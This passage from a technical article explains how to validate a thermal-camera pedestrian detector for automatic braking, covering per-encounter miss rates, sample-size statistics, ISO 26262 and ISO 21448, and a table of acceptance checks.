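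The hidden pedestrians whom Marnissi and colleagues left out also matter, because they make up about a fifth of the pedestrians in KAIST and include people stepping out from between parked cars.

Other thermal datasets fill some of these gaps. Ghari and colleagues list SCUT, which has about 11 hours of night-time recordings and 7,000 different pedestrians, some less than 30 pixels tall. ZUT covers fog and heavy rain in four European countries and includes the outside temperature, the car's speed and the brake pedal position. Both are useful for early tests, but a carmaker still needs recordings from its own camera, mounted where it will sit on the car. Fewer than 6% of the studies in Ghari and colleagues' survey used video that the researchers had recorded themselves on real roads.

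The final report should give the miss rate for each band of distance, separately for adults and children. Metres are a safer unit for these bands than the pedestrian's height in pixels, which depends on the lens. The recording car can measure the distance with lidar, even if the production car won't have it.

### Count people instead of frames

Each pedestrian appears in many frames, so missing someone in one frame may do no harm. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in each frame and the misses are independent, it will miss about 0.2% of them ($0.3^5$) in five consecutive frames. If it misses the same 30% of people in every frame, it will miss 30% of them in all five. The per-frame miss rate is 30% in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

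A detector that misses a pedestrian in one thermal frame is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next few frames. If a coat is the same temperature as the wall behind it, it will still be a fifth of a second later. The view also hardly changes between frames, since at KAIST's 20 frames a second, a car at 40 mph moves only 0.9 m from one frame to the next.

The car's rule for confirming a detection also matters. The table compares a car that accepts one detection in five frames with a car that requires three. In every row, the detector misses 30% of pedestrians per frame.

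| How the misses are spread | Person missed if one detection is enough | Person missed if the car requires three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 30% chance for everyone | 0.2% | 16% |
| A fifth of people missed in 90% of frames, the rest in 15% | 12% | 22% |
| 30% of people missed in every frame, the rest never | 30% | 30% |

Even if misses are independent from frame to frame, requiring three detections in five frames instead of one raises the risk of missing a pedestrian from 0.2% to 16%. The car can wait for more frames, but at 40 mph and 30 frames a second, it travels another 3 m in five frames. Waiting helps little if the detector keeps missing the same person.

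The test should count encounters. An encounter starts when a person who could enter the car's path comes within range, and the detector passes if the system confirms the person while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance. The test has to use the same confidence threshold and confirmation rule that the car will use. The log-average miss rate can't replace this test, because it averages over nine thresholds and doesn't show how the detector performs at the one the car will use. Nor can the threshold simply be copied from the visible-light detector, because the adapted detector's confidences may be badly calibrated.

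KAIST would allow a basic version of this test. Hwang and colleagues gave each pedestrian a label that stays the same from frame to frame, and the average person stays in view for 3.74 seconds. Marnissi and colleagues tested their detector on only every twentieth frame, or one per second, so a typical person appears in three or four test images. Their miss rate could mean that the detector missed some people the whole time they were in view, or that it missed many people briefly. Running the detector on every frame and grouping the results by person would show which.

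False alarms should also be measured by their effect, as the number of unwarranted braking requests per hour of driving. Counting frames can mislead, because a warm bin detected as a pedestrian in 40 consecutive frames may cause only one needless stop, while 40 brief false alarms in different places may cause none.

### How many encounters are enough

If a detector's true risk of missing a person is $p$ per encounter, its chance of completing $n$ independent encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1\%$ and $n=3{,}000$, that chance is 5%. So if the detector misses nobody in 3,000 encounters, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the risk after $n$ encounters without a miss is $3/n$.

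| People missed | Encounters needed to support a risk below 1% | Encounters needed to support a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The carmaker has to set the number of encounters in advance. If the detector misses one person in 3,000 encounters and the carmaker then keeps testing until the total looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

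Public datasets are too small to support claims of this kind. KAIST has 1,182 different pedestrians across its training and test sets. Even if a detector were tested on all of them and missed none, the result would support only a claim that its risk of missing a pedestrian is below 0.25%.

SCUT has enough people on paper, but they all appear in about 11 hours of recordings. People on the same street on the same evening share the weather, the temperature of the road and much of the background, so the detector tends to find or miss them together. If each drive supplies $m$ people and their results have a correlation of $r$, the number of encounters that count as independent is roughly

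$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With ten people per drive and a correlation of 0.2 between encounters in the same drive, 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and a test with no misses supports a miss risk below 0.28%. Recording on more evenings in different places therefore helps more than recording one busy street for longer.

An overall result can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 2,900 of the encounters were on cold, dry nights and 100 were on warm evenings, when the road can be as warm as a pedestrian's clothes. If the detector misses no one, the carmaker can claim a risk of a miss below about 0.1% for the cold nights but only below 3% for the warm evenings. The carmaker therefore needs a separate sample for each condition in which a thermal camera could fail.

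The same arithmetic applies to needless braking. If the system makes no needless braking requests in 3,000 hours of driving, the rate is below one per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. These hours are easier to collect than encounters, because the system can run in ordinary cars, disconnected from the brakes, while a person drives, and engineers need to review only the moments when it would have braked.

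### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 ask for

Two international standards each cover part of the safety case for a system like this. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction, as with a frozen thermal image, a broken cable or a memory error. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still control the car. The rating, from A to D, determines how rigorous the development and testing must be.

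ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. Most failures of an adapted detector are of this kind. For example, if alignment has given thermal pedestrians the features of posts, the car won't brake for them, even though no part is broken and no self-check will report a fault.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer has to identify conditions that could trigger a failure, such as a warm road at dusk or water on the lens, and show that the remaining risk in them is acceptable. It must also look for dangerous situations that nobody thought of, which is a reason to include ordinary drives not chosen for their difficulty. This work continues after the car goes on sale, because use may reveal new hazards.

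Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or a minimum number of encounters. ISO 26262 has numerical targets, but they apply to random hardware failures. The manufacturer therefore has to choose and justify its own limits for detection. Mean average precision on FLIR would be a weak justification, because it doesn't measure performance by distance, per encounter or at the braking threshold.

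The limits in the following table are suggestions for a detector that is allowed to trigger the brakes without confirmation from another sensor. If the car also uses radar or a visible-light detector to detect pedestrians, the carmaker could justify looser limits, provided it has measured how often the sensors miss the same person.

| Check | What to do | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | Compare the dates, routes and people in all training, selection and test drives | No drive, street section or known person appears in both training and the final test |
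| Fair baseline | Train the unadapted detector with the same network, pretraining, image changes and weight averaging, three times or more | The adapted detector's lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs |
| Model choice | Choose the checkpoint, settings and threshold on separate labelled drives | Engineers ran the final test once, on a frozen version |
| Distance | Report misses by distance for adults and children | The detector meets the encounter limit at the stopping distance for the car's highest permitted braking speed, on dry and wet roads |
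| Missed people | Count encounters with the car's own threshold and confirmation rule | No misses in the equivalent of 3,000 independent encounters, or one in 4,750, with the number fixed in advance |
| Difficult conditions | Test warm evenings, rain, heavy clothing and partly hidden people separately | No misses in 300 independent encounters for each condition, or the system switches off in that condition and tells the driver |
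| Needless braking | Record braking requests with the brakes disconnected | No unwarranted request in 3,000 hours |
| Confidence | Compare confidence with the share of correct detections near the braking threshold | They differ by less than 5 percentage points in each condition |
| Faults | Cover the lens, freeze the image and disconnect the camera | The system notices each fault and warns the driver |
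| Changes | List every new lens, camera, image conversion and repeated adaptation | The detector has passed the affected checks again on new drives |
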